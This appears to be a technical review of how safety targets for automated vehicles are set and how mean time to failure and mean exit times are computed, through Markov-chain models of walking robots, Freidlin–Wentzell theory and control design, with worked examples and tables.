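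In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which covers AI components. Its final draft has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. But according to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already worked out the error rate allowed for each AI component. They argue that the existing standards don't show how to work out that rate for a car that drives itself without constant supervision.

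*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which cover automated driving, both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline.

### Targets for the whole vehicle

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, propose a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They put the rate for human drivers at 10⁻⁶ and assume that society would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer. They base this judgement about public opinion loosely on deaths from air bags and on aviation standards.

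Their safety model covers only accidents that the automated car causes. No driver can avoid every collision, because a car surrounded by others in heavy traffic has nowhere to go if one swerves into it.

Other developers state a goal as a mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is usually a collision. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) starts from a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ injury accidents per hour for human drivers, or one every 50,000 hours. An MTBF of a million hours would be 20 times better. But a million such cars on the road at once would still average one accident an hour, which Weast thinks the public might not accept. He therefore uses a goal of ten million hours between failures of the sensing system, which he would reach by combining two independent sets of sensors.

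*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) also proposes one to ten million hours, but counts only collisions that cause severe or fatal injuries. It estimates one such accident per 130,000 hours on German highways in 2019, dividing 252.8 billion kilometres by an assumed speed of 100 km/h and by 19,980 accidents. By this estimate, an MTBF of a million hours is only about eight times better than a human driver, not 20.

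BMW based its target on the human accident rate in the conditions where its system would operate. Its first Level 3 system lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues describe a requirement that the system cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers at each of three levels of severity, with an extra safety factor. Their illustrative figures for human drivers are 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours. The limit for severe injuries and deaths together would then be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, before the safety factor.

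Next, the developers work out how often the car may behave dangerously in each situation. For brief events, such as another car cutting in, they use a chain of probabilities:

injury rate = rate of the event × chance of a wrong response × chance of a collision × chance of injury

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in front of a vehicle once per 100 hours, half of the vehicle's wrong responses lead to a collision, and one in 20 collisions causes a severe injury. If the limit for this situation is 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, the vehicle may respond wrongly to at most one cut-in in 25,000.

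For longer situations, such as following a truck, they replace the first two terms with the share of driving time spent in the situation and the rate of dangerous behaviour during it. If the car spends a fifth of its time behind trucks and the other figures stay the same, it must not behave dangerously more than twice per million hours of following them. The two calculations correspond to the two measures in IEC 61508, a probability per demand and a rate per hour.

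### From perception errors to collisions

Oboril and colleagues use a similar chain to find how often a car's perception system may miss an object. A missed car on the road ahead causes a collision only if the situation is already dangerous, so their model multiplies two quantities:

collision rate = rate of missed objects × share of time in dangerous situations

They estimated the second quantity from 150 hours of drone recordings of German highways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the car in front was braking or a collision was less than five seconds away.

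| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives 19.9%, so about one missed object in five would lead to a collision. To reach an MTBF of a million hours, the perception system can therefore miss an object that could cause a severe collision at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in 200,000 hours.

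To show the reverse calculation, Oboril and colleagues tested PointPillars, an academic detector that uses only lidar, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. It made three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. The model gave a mean time between collisions of 25 minutes. A real automated car would have several kinds of sensor and should do much better.

The answer also depends on how one counts errors. The recordings have five frames per second, and the model treats every missed frame as a separate error that causes a collision if the situation is dangerous. A car that fails to detect another for a fifth of a second would rarely hit it. Counting the three misses instead of the 17 missed frames would raise the MTBF to 2.3 hours.

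The model can also underestimate the collision rate, because it assumes that missed objects and dangerous situations are independent. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and rain makes misses ten times as frequent and raises the share of time in dangerous situations from 18% to 38%. The true collision rate would be 43% higher than the rate calculated from the two averages.

### Equal rates for different events

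The targets differ in the event they count as well as in the number.

| Source | Event | Limit or goal per hour |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | Dangerous failure of one safety function | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | Random hardware failure that violates one safety goal | 10⁻⁸ |
| Oboril and colleagues | Missed object that could cause a severe collision | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Oboril and colleagues | Collision with severe or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
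| Weast | Sensing failure that could prevent a safe response | 10⁻⁷ |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Death in an accident that the automated car causes | 10⁻⁹ |

A car could meet the ASIL D limit for every safety goal and still crash every day because of a software flaw. Even two targets for collisions can be hard to compare when one counts severe collisions and the other counts fatal ones. In BMW's illustrative figures, one severe collision in 15 is fatal. At that ratio, an MTBF of ten million hours for severe collisions means 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ fatal collisions per hour, nearly seven times the limit that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose.

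Comparisons with human drivers are also misleading if the two rates cover different accidents. BMW excludes collisions that other road users cause and its system can't prevent. If the human rate included such collisions, the automated car would look safer than it is.

The acceptable rate also depends on whether someone can correct the failure. Werling and colleagues suggest that a lane-keeping system could be allowed to drift out of its lane once every 1,000 hours if it steers gently and the driver is paying attention. That rate is 100,000 times the ASIL D limit for hardware. If the driver is looking away, the same drift could cause a crash.

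## Computing mean time to failure from a model

A target for the mean time to failure is useful only if engineers can tell whether a design meets it. If nobody has built the machine yet, or it fails too rarely to observe, they can calculate the mean from a model of the machine, its controller and the disturbances. The usual model is a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. Byl and Tedrake applied the method to walking robots in *Metastable Walking Machines* (2009), and later researchers have used it to compare controllers.

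### From simulated steps to a mean

The calculation has five stages:

1. Choose when to record the state. For a walking robot, this is usually once per step, such as when a foot lands.
2. Divide the possible states into cells, each covering a small range of joint angles and speeds.
3. From each cell, simulate one step under the controller for every disturbance in the model. The probability of moving from cell i to cell j is the total probability of the disturbances that lead there.
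4. Put all failures into a single absorbing state, which the system can't leave. This doesn't change anything that happens before the first failure.
5. Solve an equation for the mean number of steps from each cell.

For the equation, let Q be the table of transition probabilities without the failed state, and let mᵢ be the mean number of steps to failure from cell i. A working system always takes one more step. If it survives that step, it has the mean of its new cell still to go. Therefore

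mᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ mⱼ

or, for all cells together, m = 1 + Qm. The step on which the system fails counts as a step.

A chain with three states shows how this works.

| From | To nominal | To perturbed | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Perturbed | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two equations are

m(nominal) = 1 + 0.9 m(nominal) + 0.1 m(perturbed)

m(perturbed) = 1 + 0.89 m(nominal) + 0.1 m(perturbed)

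The first equation simplifies to m(nominal) = 10 + m(perturbed). Substituting this into the second equation gives a mean time to failure of 990 steps from the perturbed state, and therefore 1,000 from the nominal state.

### Why the starting state hardly matters

The two mean times to failure differ by only 1%, although a perturbed run can fail on its next step and a nominal run cannot. A run that starts perturbed has a 1% chance of failing on its first step, which shortens its expected life by 1% of 1,000 steps, or ten steps. After that step, the starting state makes almost no difference, because 10% of the runs that started nominal are now perturbed, as are 10.1% of the surviving runs that started perturbed.

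The surviving runs soon settle into a fixed mixture of 89.99% nominal and 10.01% perturbed. This mixture is the *quasi-stationary distribution*, which roboticists also call the metastable distribution. *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025) credits the term "quasi-stationary" to the statistician Bartlett, who pointed out that a process certain to die out may last long enough for its behaviour before then to matter.

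Only perturbed systems can fail, and each does so with probability 0.01 per step. They make up 10.01% of this mixture, so its failure rate is 0.01 × 10.01%, or about 0.001 per step. The survivors keep the same proportions after each step, so the rate stays constant. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) adds that, for a system starting from this distribution, the state from which it fails is independent of when it fails.

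The probability of surviving a step is the largest *eigenvalue* of Q, written λ. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. Here, the vector is the quasi-stationary distribution, which loses 0.1% of its total at every step but keeps its proportions. The failure rate and mean follow directly:

failure rate = 1 − λ = 0.001001 per step

MTTF = 1/(1 − λ) = 999 steps

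Papers that keep the failed state in the matrix call λ the second-largest eigenvalue, because the failed state adds an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) gives the general theorem for a finite chain in which every working state can lead to every other. Such a chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, and the starting state eventually affects the survival probability only by a constant factor. In the example, 90.6% of runs that start nominal survive 100 steps, compared with 89.7% of those that start perturbed. After 1,000 steps, 36.8% and 36.4% survive, respectively.

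### When the starting state does matter

A single mean describes the system well only if the effect of the starting state fades long before the system is likely to fail. Saglam and Byl compare the two times with a *memory constant*, (1 − λ)/(1 − |λ′|), where λ′ is the second-largest eigenvalue of Q. In the three-state chain the constant is 0.001, so the effect fades in about a thousandth of the time to failure.

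Their example of slow forgetting is a traveller who moves at random between eight European cities until reaching Istanbul. The memory constant is 0.37. The mean time to reach Istanbul is 7.5 days overall, but 1.3 days from Athens and 10.7 from Madrid. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation* (Er and Ankaralı, 2022) reports a similar problem in a simulated hopping robot. The robot fell after about 120 hops on average, and each hop removed only 14% of the influence of its starting height, so the mean depended strongly on that height.

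A system may also have several traps, or groups of states that it rarely leaves except by failing. Suppose a robot has two gaits and almost never switches between them. One gait fails on average once in 1,000 steps and the other once in 10,000. If half the runs start in each gait, the true mean time to failure is 5,500 steps, but the eigenvalue formula gives 10,000 because almost all the runs that survive for a long time are in the better gait. The failure rate at the start is 5.5 times the formula's rate.

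The eigenvalue formula also ignores the risk of failing at the start. If the robot in the three-state chain first had to stand up, and fell 30% of the time while doing so, its mean time to failure would drop to about 700 steps, but the formula would still give 999.

In some systems, the distribution of survivors never settles. Byl and Tedrake simulated a walker on terrain that repeated every seven metres, and the probabilities rose and fell with each repetition.

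### Simulated walkers on rough ground

The simplest machine that Byl and Tedrake studied was a rimless wheel, a hub with eight spokes that rolls downhill from one spoke to the next. On a constant slope of 8° it would roll forever. They varied the slope randomly at each step, with a standard deviation of 1.5°, and divided the wheel's speed into 250 discrete values. The mean time to failure was about 643,600 steps. It was almost the same from every starting speed, because the influence of that speed halved with each step. Most failures happened suddenly from ordinary speeds, so watching for a gradual slowdown would rarely have predicted them.

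They then simulated an unpowered walker with two stiff legs, on a slope that averaged 4° and varied with a standard deviation of 0.5°. It took 180,000 steps on average before falling. A version with its mass distributed differently took about 20. Both can walk forever on a constant slope, so an analysis without noise would have classed both as stable.

The next walker had a motor at the hip and could push off with its feet. The height of the ground changed randomly at each step. The table gives the mean number of steps before a fall, with the unpowered walker for comparison.

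| Walker | Height varies by 0.5 cm | Height varies by 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Unpowered, walking downhill | 9.3 | Not given |
| Powered, with no view of the ground ahead | About 10,000 | 76 |
| Powered, with the height of the next step known | More than a billion | 12,000 |

The variation is a standard deviation. Knowing the height of one step ahead multiplied the mean time to failure by about 160 on the rougher ground and by at least 100,000 on the smoother ground.

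In *Quantifying and Optimizing Robustness of Bipedal Walking Gaits on Rough Terrain*, Saglam and Byl (2015) compared six controllers for a simulated robot with a torso and two jointed legs. All six could walk indefinitely on flat ground. On slopes with a standard deviation of 1°, the mean number of steps before failure ranged from about two to more than a hundred trillion.

| Version of the controller | Joints follow smooth paths | Joints move to fixed targets |
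|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 5.9 | 320,000 |
| Adjusted to save energy | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Adjusted to increase the mean | 113 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

Saving energy made the better starting controller almost useless on rough ground, and its performance on flat ground would not have revealed this. These mean times to failure are cautious in one respect, because the model counts events such as a foot slipping as failures even if a real robot might recover.

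Other changes had similarly large effects. In *Switching policies for metastable walking*, a robot that switched between two controllers took over ten million times as many steps before falling as it did with either one alone. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (Benallegue, Laumond and Berthoz, 2020) compared a walker with a rigid neck to one that kept its head upright. With slopes varying by 0.01 radians (about 0.6°), the rigid-necked walker averaged 23 steps before falling, while the one that kept its head upright averaged several million.

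### Learned controllers and mixed disturbances

The method treats the controller as a black box, so it also works for controllers learned by trial and error. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, trained one simulated walker without disturbances and another with random pushes. They tested both with very brief pushes of 1,000 newtons in 60% of gait cycles. The walker trained without disturbances averaged 32 steps before failing, while the one trained with pushes averaged 10,467.

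Once every push had been simulated from every cell, the probabilities of the pushes could be changed without new simulations. When pushes came in only 20% of cycles, the first walker's mean time to failure rose from 32 steps to 117.

The same technique showed that combining disturbances can be dangerous. In the model, the second walker never fell under forward pushes of 600 newtons in 40% of cycles, or under equally frequent backward pushes. But when half the pushes were forward and half backward, at the same total frequency, the mean time to failure was 32,260. A push in one direction could leave the walker in a state from which a push in the other direction made it fall, so testing each direction separately would have missed these falls.

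The mean also depended on the timing of the pushes. With a 2% chance of a push in each gait cycle, the second walker averaged 958,000 cycles before failing if no push came in the first tenth of a second. When the model included early pushes, the mean dropped to 4,900. Leaving them out would overestimate the mean by a factor of almost 200, even if the rest of the calculation were accurate.

### Too many cells

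The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. The robot with a torso and jointed legs has five angles and five speeds, so dividing each into only ten ranges would give ten billion cells. Er and Ankaralı report that simulating one step of such a robot took up to half a second, so even a million simulations could take more than five days.

A good controller keeps the robot in a small part of this space, so researchers often create cells only where the robot can go. They start from one working state, simulate every disturbance and add a cell whenever the robot reaches somewhere new. *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gillen and Byl, 2020) applies this approach to a hopping robot with a learned controller and a 12-dimensional state. The number of cells grew as if the state had only three or four dimensions.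 At a dimension of 3.2, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by about nine, compared with 4,096 for a full 12-dimensional grid.

The number of states in the model depends on the disturbances as well as the controller. When Talele and Byl increased the number of possible pushes from 4 to 20, the model of their second walker grew from 857 to 20,660 states.

Byl and Tedrake suggest avoiding cells in larger problems. A learning algorithm can estimate the mean time to failure from experience if it receives one point for each step before a fall. In principle, this could work on a real robot without a model, but the robot would have to fall often enough to provide data.

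### Small errors in rare transitions

The MTTF depends on the small difference between λ and 1, so a slight error in λ can change it greatly. For the hopping robot, Er and Ankaralı obtained an eigenvalue of 0.9917 from 6.6 million simulations and 0.9877 from a faster method that used 660 simulations. The two eigenvalues differ by 0.4%, but they give MTTFs of 120 and 81 hops.

The three-state chain is just as sensitive. If a nominal system could also fail directly, with a probability of one in 1,000 per step, the mean time to failure from the nominal state would be 526 steps instead of 1,000. An engineer who simulated 300 steps from that state would have a 74% chance of seeing no direct failures and therefore estimating their probability as zero.

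Dividing the states into cells can make the calculated mean too low or too high. When a simulated step ended between the centres of cells, Byl and Tedrake spread its probability over several neighbouring cells. This adds noise that the real machine doesn't have, so they expected their means to be too low. Gillen and Byl calculated a mean of 110 steps with their finest cells, but 2,500 simulated runs averaged 85.

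Checking calculated means against simulation is practical only when failures are frequent. Saglam and Byl compared six of their calculated means with simulated runs on rougher ground, where the robot took between one and eleven steps. Five were within about 10%, and the sixth was 27% too low. The comparison left out the first step and any run that ended on it, so it doesn't cover failures at the start.

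Their highest mean, 1.6 × 10¹⁴ steps, is too long to check by simulation. It is also slightly above 10¹⁴, roughly the point where they consider the computer's arithmetic to become unreliable because λ is almost indistinguishable from 1. At two steps a second, the robot would walk for 2.5 million years. The slope is the model's only source of randomness, so the figure leaves out worn motors, faulty sensors and slippery ground. It is good evidence that this controller handles slopes better than the other five, but not that a real robot would walk for nearly that long.

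### The spread around the mean

Even a correct mean does not measure the spread of times to failure. For walking robots, that spread can be as wide as in Saglam and Byl's coin-tossing example. In Gillen and Byl's simulated runs, the mean was 85 steps and the standard deviation was 80.

Engineers can get the full distribution of the time to failure from the same matrix. The probability of surviving n steps from cell i is the sum of row i of Qⁿ. If the failure rate is constant, a robot that must complete 1,000 steps with 99% probability needs a mean time to failure of about 100,000 steps, not 1,000.

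## How mean exit time grows with safety margin and noise

For one of Byl and Tedrake's simulated walkers, halving the variation in ground height raised the mean time to failure from 76 steps to about 10,000. Such large jumps are typical of stable systems with small disturbances, because the mean exit time grows exponentially as the noise weakens. *Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications* (Aleksian and Villeneuve, 2025) traces the theory behind this growth to work by Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell in the late 1960s.

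### The least effort that causes an exit

The theory covers systems whose state X changes according to

dX = b(X) dt + √ε dW

The *drift* b(X) is the motion the system would have without noise, including the effect of its controller. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The *noise intensity* ε is the variance that the noise adds per unit time. Without noise, the system would return from anywhere in the safe set to a single stable point.

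For the system to follow a different path x(t), the noise has to supply the difference between the path's velocity and the drift. The *action* of a path measures the total effort this takes:

S = ½ ∫ |dx/dt − b(x)|² dt

A path that follows the drift has zero action. The probability that the system stays close to any other path is roughly exp(−S/ε), where S is that path's action.

The *quasipotential* of a state is the smallest action of any path that reaches it from the stable point. Its lowest value on the boundary of the safe set is the quasipotential height, V, which is the least effort that noise must spend to push the system out. Freidlin and Wentzell proved that, as ε approaches zero,

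ε × ln(mean exit time) → V

The mean exit time grows roughly like exp(V/ε). The system keeps returning to its stable point, and each time the noise may push it out. If this happens with probability about exp(−V/ε) per return, the system exits after about exp(V/ε) returns on average.

Arrhenius' law in chemistry has the same form, with a reaction's rate depending exponentially on an energy barrier divided by the temperature. *Freidlin-Wentzell collision-laws between self-stabilizing diffusions* (Jabir and Tugaut, 2026) shows that a similar law governs the first near-collision between two randomly disturbed agents that would otherwise settle in different places.

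The exponential also explains where systems leave the safe set. Suppose one exit point has an action of 1 and another has an action of 1.2. At a noise intensity of 0.1, exit through the first point is about seven times as likely as exit through the second. At 0.02 it is about 22,000 times as likely, so almost every failure happens at the first point. Extra protection would therefore help most at the exit point with the lowest action.

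Kularatne, Forgoston and Hsieh (2019), in *Using control to shape stochastic escape and switching dynamics*, simulated a particle in a flow with two neighbouring whirlpools, a common model of ocean circulation. As they lowered the noise, raising 1/ε from 20 to 80 in steps of ten, the mean time to leave the first whirlpool rose from about 3 seconds to 6, 12, 26, 57, 122 and 262. Each step roughly doubled the time, as an exponential law predicts.

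### A linear example

In the simplest stable system, a pull towards zero grows in proportion to the displacement:

dX = −θX dt + σ dW

The noise intensity is σ². Without noise, a displacement shrinks to 37% of its size in one *relaxation time*, 1/θ. Without a boundary, X would settle into a normal distribution with standard deviation s, where s² = σ²/(2θ). The system is safe while |X| is below a.

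The cheapest way out is the natural return path run backwards, with velocity θx. The noise must supply 2θx at each point, half to cancel the pull and half to move outward. The action of this path is θa², so

V/σ² = θa²/σ² = a²/(2s²)

Leaving faster requires more action. A path that reaches the boundary at constant speed in a tenth of the relaxation time has 5.5 times the minimum action. Staying near the boundary also adds action, because the noise has to keep cancelling the pull back toward equilibrium.

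Grebenkov (2014), in *First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles*, derives the exact mean exit time. From a start at 0, it is

mean exit time = (1/θ) × ∫ exp(y²/2) G(y) dy, from y = 0 to a/s

where G(y) = ∫ exp(−z²/2) dz, from z = 0 to y

When a is much larger than s, G(y) is close to √(π/2) over the part of the range that matters, and nearly all of the outer integral comes from values of y near a/s. This gives the leading term:

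mean exit time ≈ (1/θ) × √(π/2) × (s/a) × exp(a²/(2s²))

| Safety margin, a/s | Exact mean, in relaxation times | Leading term | Exact mean if the relaxation time is one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 43 seconds |
| 4 | 1,008 | 934 | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 70,400 | 67,300 | 20 hours |
| 6 | 14.1 million | 13.7 million | 164 days |

Doubling the margin from three standard deviations to six multiplies the mean exit time by about 330,000. With a relaxation time of one second, a margin of 7.84 standard deviations would give a mean exit time of a billion hours, which matches aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

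As with the simulated walkers, the starting state hardly affects the mean exit time. With the boundary at 6s, even starting at 5s shortens it by only 0.5%.

### Errors in the noise estimate

The formula is as sensitive to errors in s as it is to changes in the margin. Suppose an engineer believes the boundary is six standard deviations away, but the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the estimate. The real margin is then five standard deviations, and the mean exit time is 70,400 relaxation times. The engineer's figure of 14.1 million is 200 times too high.

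| True s, compared with the estimate | Overstatement of the mean exit time at an estimated margin of 6s |
|---|---|
| 1% higher | 1.4 times |
| 5% higher | 5 times |
| 10% higher | 20 times |
| 20% higher | 200 times |

With 200 independent measurements of X, the estimate of s has a standard error of about 5%. Reducing it to 1% would take 5,000 measurements. An engineer with 200 measurements could allow for two standard errors by raising s by 10%, which would cut the calculated mean exit time from 14.1 million relaxation times to about 690,000.

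Even with more measurements, the noise that would carry the system six standard deviations from the centre also remains uncertain. If X follows a normal distribution, 99.7% of the measurements lie within three standard deviations of the centre, so they provide little evidence about that noise.

A steady push, such as a constant wind, has a similar effect. By Grebenkov's formulas, a push that moves the resting point a tenth of the way to the boundary cuts the mean exit time at a = 6s from 14.1 million relaxation times to about one million. If the push moves the resting point onto or past the boundary, the mean exit time no longer grows exponentially.

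### How feedback raises V

A controller that pushes the state back with a force kX adds k to the natural pull θ, so V rises from θa² to (θ + k)a². At a margin of 4s, feedback as strong as the natural pull (k = θ) raises the mean exit time from about 1,000 of the original relaxation times to about a million.

Real actuators have a maximum force, M. In the linear example, the most they can raise V is 2Ma, which they achieve by always pushing inward at full force. Feedback that grows in proportion to the displacement and reaches M only at the boundary raises V by half as much. For example, if M equals the natural pull at the boundary, constant full force triples V and proportional feedback doubles it.

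Kularatne and colleagues also found that actuator strength limits the range of achievable mean exit times. When the noise was strongest, the available force was too weak to reach the longest target times. Their controller is designed to achieve a chosen mean without information about the strength of the noise. It pushes the particle back if it nears the boundary too early, and pushes it out once most of the target time has passed. Pushing the particle out suits a marine robot that has to leave a whirlpool on schedule, but a safety controller only needs to push it back.

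For linear systems with weak noise, Meerkov and Runolfsson (1988), in *Residence time control*, showed that a controller can achieve any mean exit time if it can act wherever the noise enters. Otherwise, the mean exit time has an upper bound, however much force the controller applies.

*Output Aiming Control* (Meerkov and Runolfsson, 1987) examined systems in which only one output has to stay within limits. The exponent is again half the squared margin divided by the variance, however many other variables the system has. In the paper's missile model, random torques disturb the roll. The controller acts through the ailerons and can't act directly where the noise enters, but it can keep the roll angle within limits for any desired mean time.

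The exponent does have an upper bound for their flexible robot arm. A motor turns the arm at its hub while a random torque disturbs the tip. Because the arm bends, a command at the hub first moves the tip the wrong way. No controller can reduce the variance of the tip's position below 0.046 times the noise intensity, in the model's units, so the exponent can't exceed 10.87 times the squared margin divided by the noise intensity.

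Delay sets a bound of its own. Lipshutz (2017), in *Exit time asymptotics for small noise stochastic delay differential equations*, proved that mean exit times still grow exponentially when the dynamics depend on past states. A simple case shows how delay lowers the exponent. Suppose a system has no natural pull, and its controller responds to the position τ seconds ago:

dX(t) = −kX(t − τ) dt + σ dW

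The long-run variance is then

s² = σ²/(2k) × (1 + sin kτ)/cos kτ

Increasing k always reduces the variance when there is no delay, but with a delay τ the variance reaches a minimum of 1.53σ²τ at k = 0.74/τ. At higher k, the controller increasingly reacts to positions the system has already left, and at k = 1.57/τ the system becomes unstable. The exponent a²/(2s²) therefore can't exceed 0.33a²/(σ²τ). Halving the delay doubles this limit, and raising an exponent from 8 to 16 multiplies exp(V/ε) by about 3,000.

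Imperfect sensors have a similar effect. In *Theory of residence time control by output feedback*, Meerkov and Runolfsson (1991) found that noisy measurements always put an upper bound on the achievable mean exit time.

The remaining limit is control effort, such as energy use. The design method in *Output Aiming Control* minimises the output's variance plus a penalty on control effort. As the designer lowers the penalty, the exponent rises towards its maximum, or without limit if there is none. The designer can therefore stop lowering the penalty once the exponent meets the target, to avoid using more effort than necessary.

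### Control through a learned quasipotential

The quasipotential usually has no formula in systems with several dimensions. Li, Yuan and Xu (2022), in *Controlling mean exit time of stochastic dynamical systems based on quasipotential*, trained a neural network to approximate it and used the approximation to choose a controller.

The method splits the drift into two parts. One points down the slope of the quasipotential V(x) and resists an exit. The other is perpendicular to the slope and neither helps nor hinders an exit. The controller adds a force c∇V(x), which multiplies the quasipotential by 1 − 2c everywhere, so a negative c raises the barrier and a positive c lowers it. The most likely exit path stays the same, and none of the control force acts perpendicular to the slope.

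The network had four hidden layers of 20 units. Its training penalised departures from the equation that the quasipotential satisfies:

∇V · b + ½|∇V|² = 0

A function that is zero everywhere also satisfies this equation. To rule it out, Li and colleagues added 400 values calculated along individual exit paths. A later paper that models plasma, *Stochastic Dynamics of the Two-Dimensional Low-to-High Transition System Driven by Multiplicative Noise* (2026), trains its network without such precalculated values.

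Li and colleagues tested the controller on the Maier–Stein system, a standard two-dimensional example:

dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₁³ − γx₁x₂²

dx₂/dt = −(1 + x₁²)x₂

The system has stable points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the experiment measured the time to escape from the region around the left one. The sideways part is absent at γ = 1, where V is exactly 0.5, and present at γ = 5, where the network's estimate of V was about 0.48. The table gives the results for a target mean of 1,000 time units.

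| γ | Noise intensity | Mean without control | First attempt | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 58 | 878 | 951 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 270 | 1,296 | 1,015 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 39,158 | 2,645 | 1,192 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 71 | 405 | 911 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 306 | 446 | 884 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 6,245 | 520 | 890 |

For the first attempt, they chose c so that the exponential alone would equal 1,000. The true mean is the exponential multiplied by a *prefactor*, which ranged from about 0.4 to 2.6 in these runs, so the first attempts missed the target by that factor. They then simulated 1,000 exits, compared the average with the target and adjusted c. One further correction brought the 884 to 1,008. An average over 1,000 exits has a sampling error of about 3%.

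These results show that a learned quasipotential can be accurate enough to set a mean exit time, but the test conditions were favourable. The controller could push in every direction without a force limit, and it had the exact dynamics and noise intensity. The correction also requires a thousand simulated failures, so for a mean exit time of a billion hours, engineers would have to rely on the uncorrected estimate or find a faster way to simulate rare exits.

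### When the exponential law holds

The law describes the limit of weak noise, so it is accurate only when the margin is several standard deviations. In the linear example, the leading term is 12% too low at a = 3s. At a = s it gives 2.07 relaxation times, more than three times the true mean of 0.60.

The law also requires stable dynamics. In the standard version, the safe set contains one stable point and the drift points inward everywhere on the boundary. Aleksian and Villeneuve extend the law to systems that change over time, as long as those systems stay close enough to a fixed system. A machine whose restoring force steadily weakens with wear may not meet this condition.

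The noise must have light tails, meaning that very large disturbances are extremely rare. Yang and Duan (2008) note in *An intermediate regime for exit phenomena driven by non-Gaussian Lévy noises* that with some heavy-tailed noise, a single jump can carry the system out, and the mean exit time grows only as a power of 1/ε. Kularatne and colleagues tested their controller with non-normal noise and found it only slightly less accurate. But they generated that noise from the cube roots of normal random numbers, which are less prone to extreme values than normal noise, so the test doesn't show how the controller would perform with heavy tails.

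The exponential law doesn't determine the prefactor. In the linear example, the prefactor is (1/θ) × √(π/2) × (s/a), which changes more slowly than the exponential. The prefactor can be harder to find in other systems. Aleksian and Villeneuve noted in January 2025 that a general formula for the prefactor, under all of Freidlin and Wentzell's assumptions, remained unproved.

Le Peutrec, Michel and Nectoux (2025), in *Eyring-Kramers formula for the mean exit time of non-Gibbsian elliptic processes*, later proved a formula for a broad class of systems with sideways motion. They compare two systems that have the same V, and so the same barrier and easiest exit point, but sideways motion in opposite directions. When the noise is weak, their formula gives one system a mean exit time about 7.4 times as long as the other's.

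## Time to failure and survival probability as objectives

Engineers can search for the controller that lasts longest, instead of designing one and then calculating how long it lasts. The objective could be to maximise the mean time to failure (MTTF), maximise the probability of surviving a fixed number of steps, or minimise the long-run failure rate. The best controller for one of these objectives can do badly on another.

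### An equation for each objective

*Dynamic programming* finds the best action now by assuming that the best actions will follow it. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. In the equations below, P(x′|x,u) is the probability of moving from state x to state x′ after action u. The sums cover only safe states, so failure adds nothing to them.

To maximise the MTTF, the designer gives one unit of reward for every step. If M(x) is the highest achievable mean from state x, then

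M(x) = 1 + maxᵤ Σ P(x′|x,u) M(x′)

This is the earlier equation for a Markov chain, m = 1 + Qm, with a choice of action at each step.

If Sₙ(x) is the highest achievable probability of surviving n more steps, then

Sₙ(x) = maxᵤ Σ P(x′|x,u) Sₙ₋₁(x′), with S₀(x) = 1

To minimise the long-run failure rate, the designer looks for the largest λ that satisfies

λψ(x) = maxᵤ Σ P(x′|x,u) ψ(x′)

As before, λ is the long-run probability of surviving a step, so the failure rate is 1 − λ. If the function ψ is half as large at one starting state as at another, half as many runs from the first survive in the long run. Anantharam and Borkar (2015), in *A variational formula for risk-sensitive reward*, prove that the best long-run growth rate of a reward that multiplies from step to step comes from an eigenvalue equation of this form. Survival fits their framework if each safe step multiplies the reward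 by 1 and a failure multiplies it by 0. *Optimal residence time control for stochastically perturbed prescription opioid epidemic models* (2018) establishes a similar link in continuous time.

### Why the time left can change the best action

Suppose a machine with a worn part has a 2% chance of failing at each step. A repair takes one step and has a 10% chance of causing a failure, but afterwards the machine has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step.

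With five steps left, keeping the machine running gives a 90.4% chance of survival and repairing it gives 89.6%. With 50 steps left, the chances are 36% and 86%. The best policy is to repair the machine if at least six steps remain and otherwise to keep it running. A policy that depends only on the machine's condition can't switch actions based on the number of steps left.

The equations for the MTTF and the long-run failure rate don't contain the time left, so the best policy for each doesn't depend on it. Both policies include the repair, which raises the MTTF from 50 steps to 901 and lowers the long-run failure rate from 2% to 0.1%.

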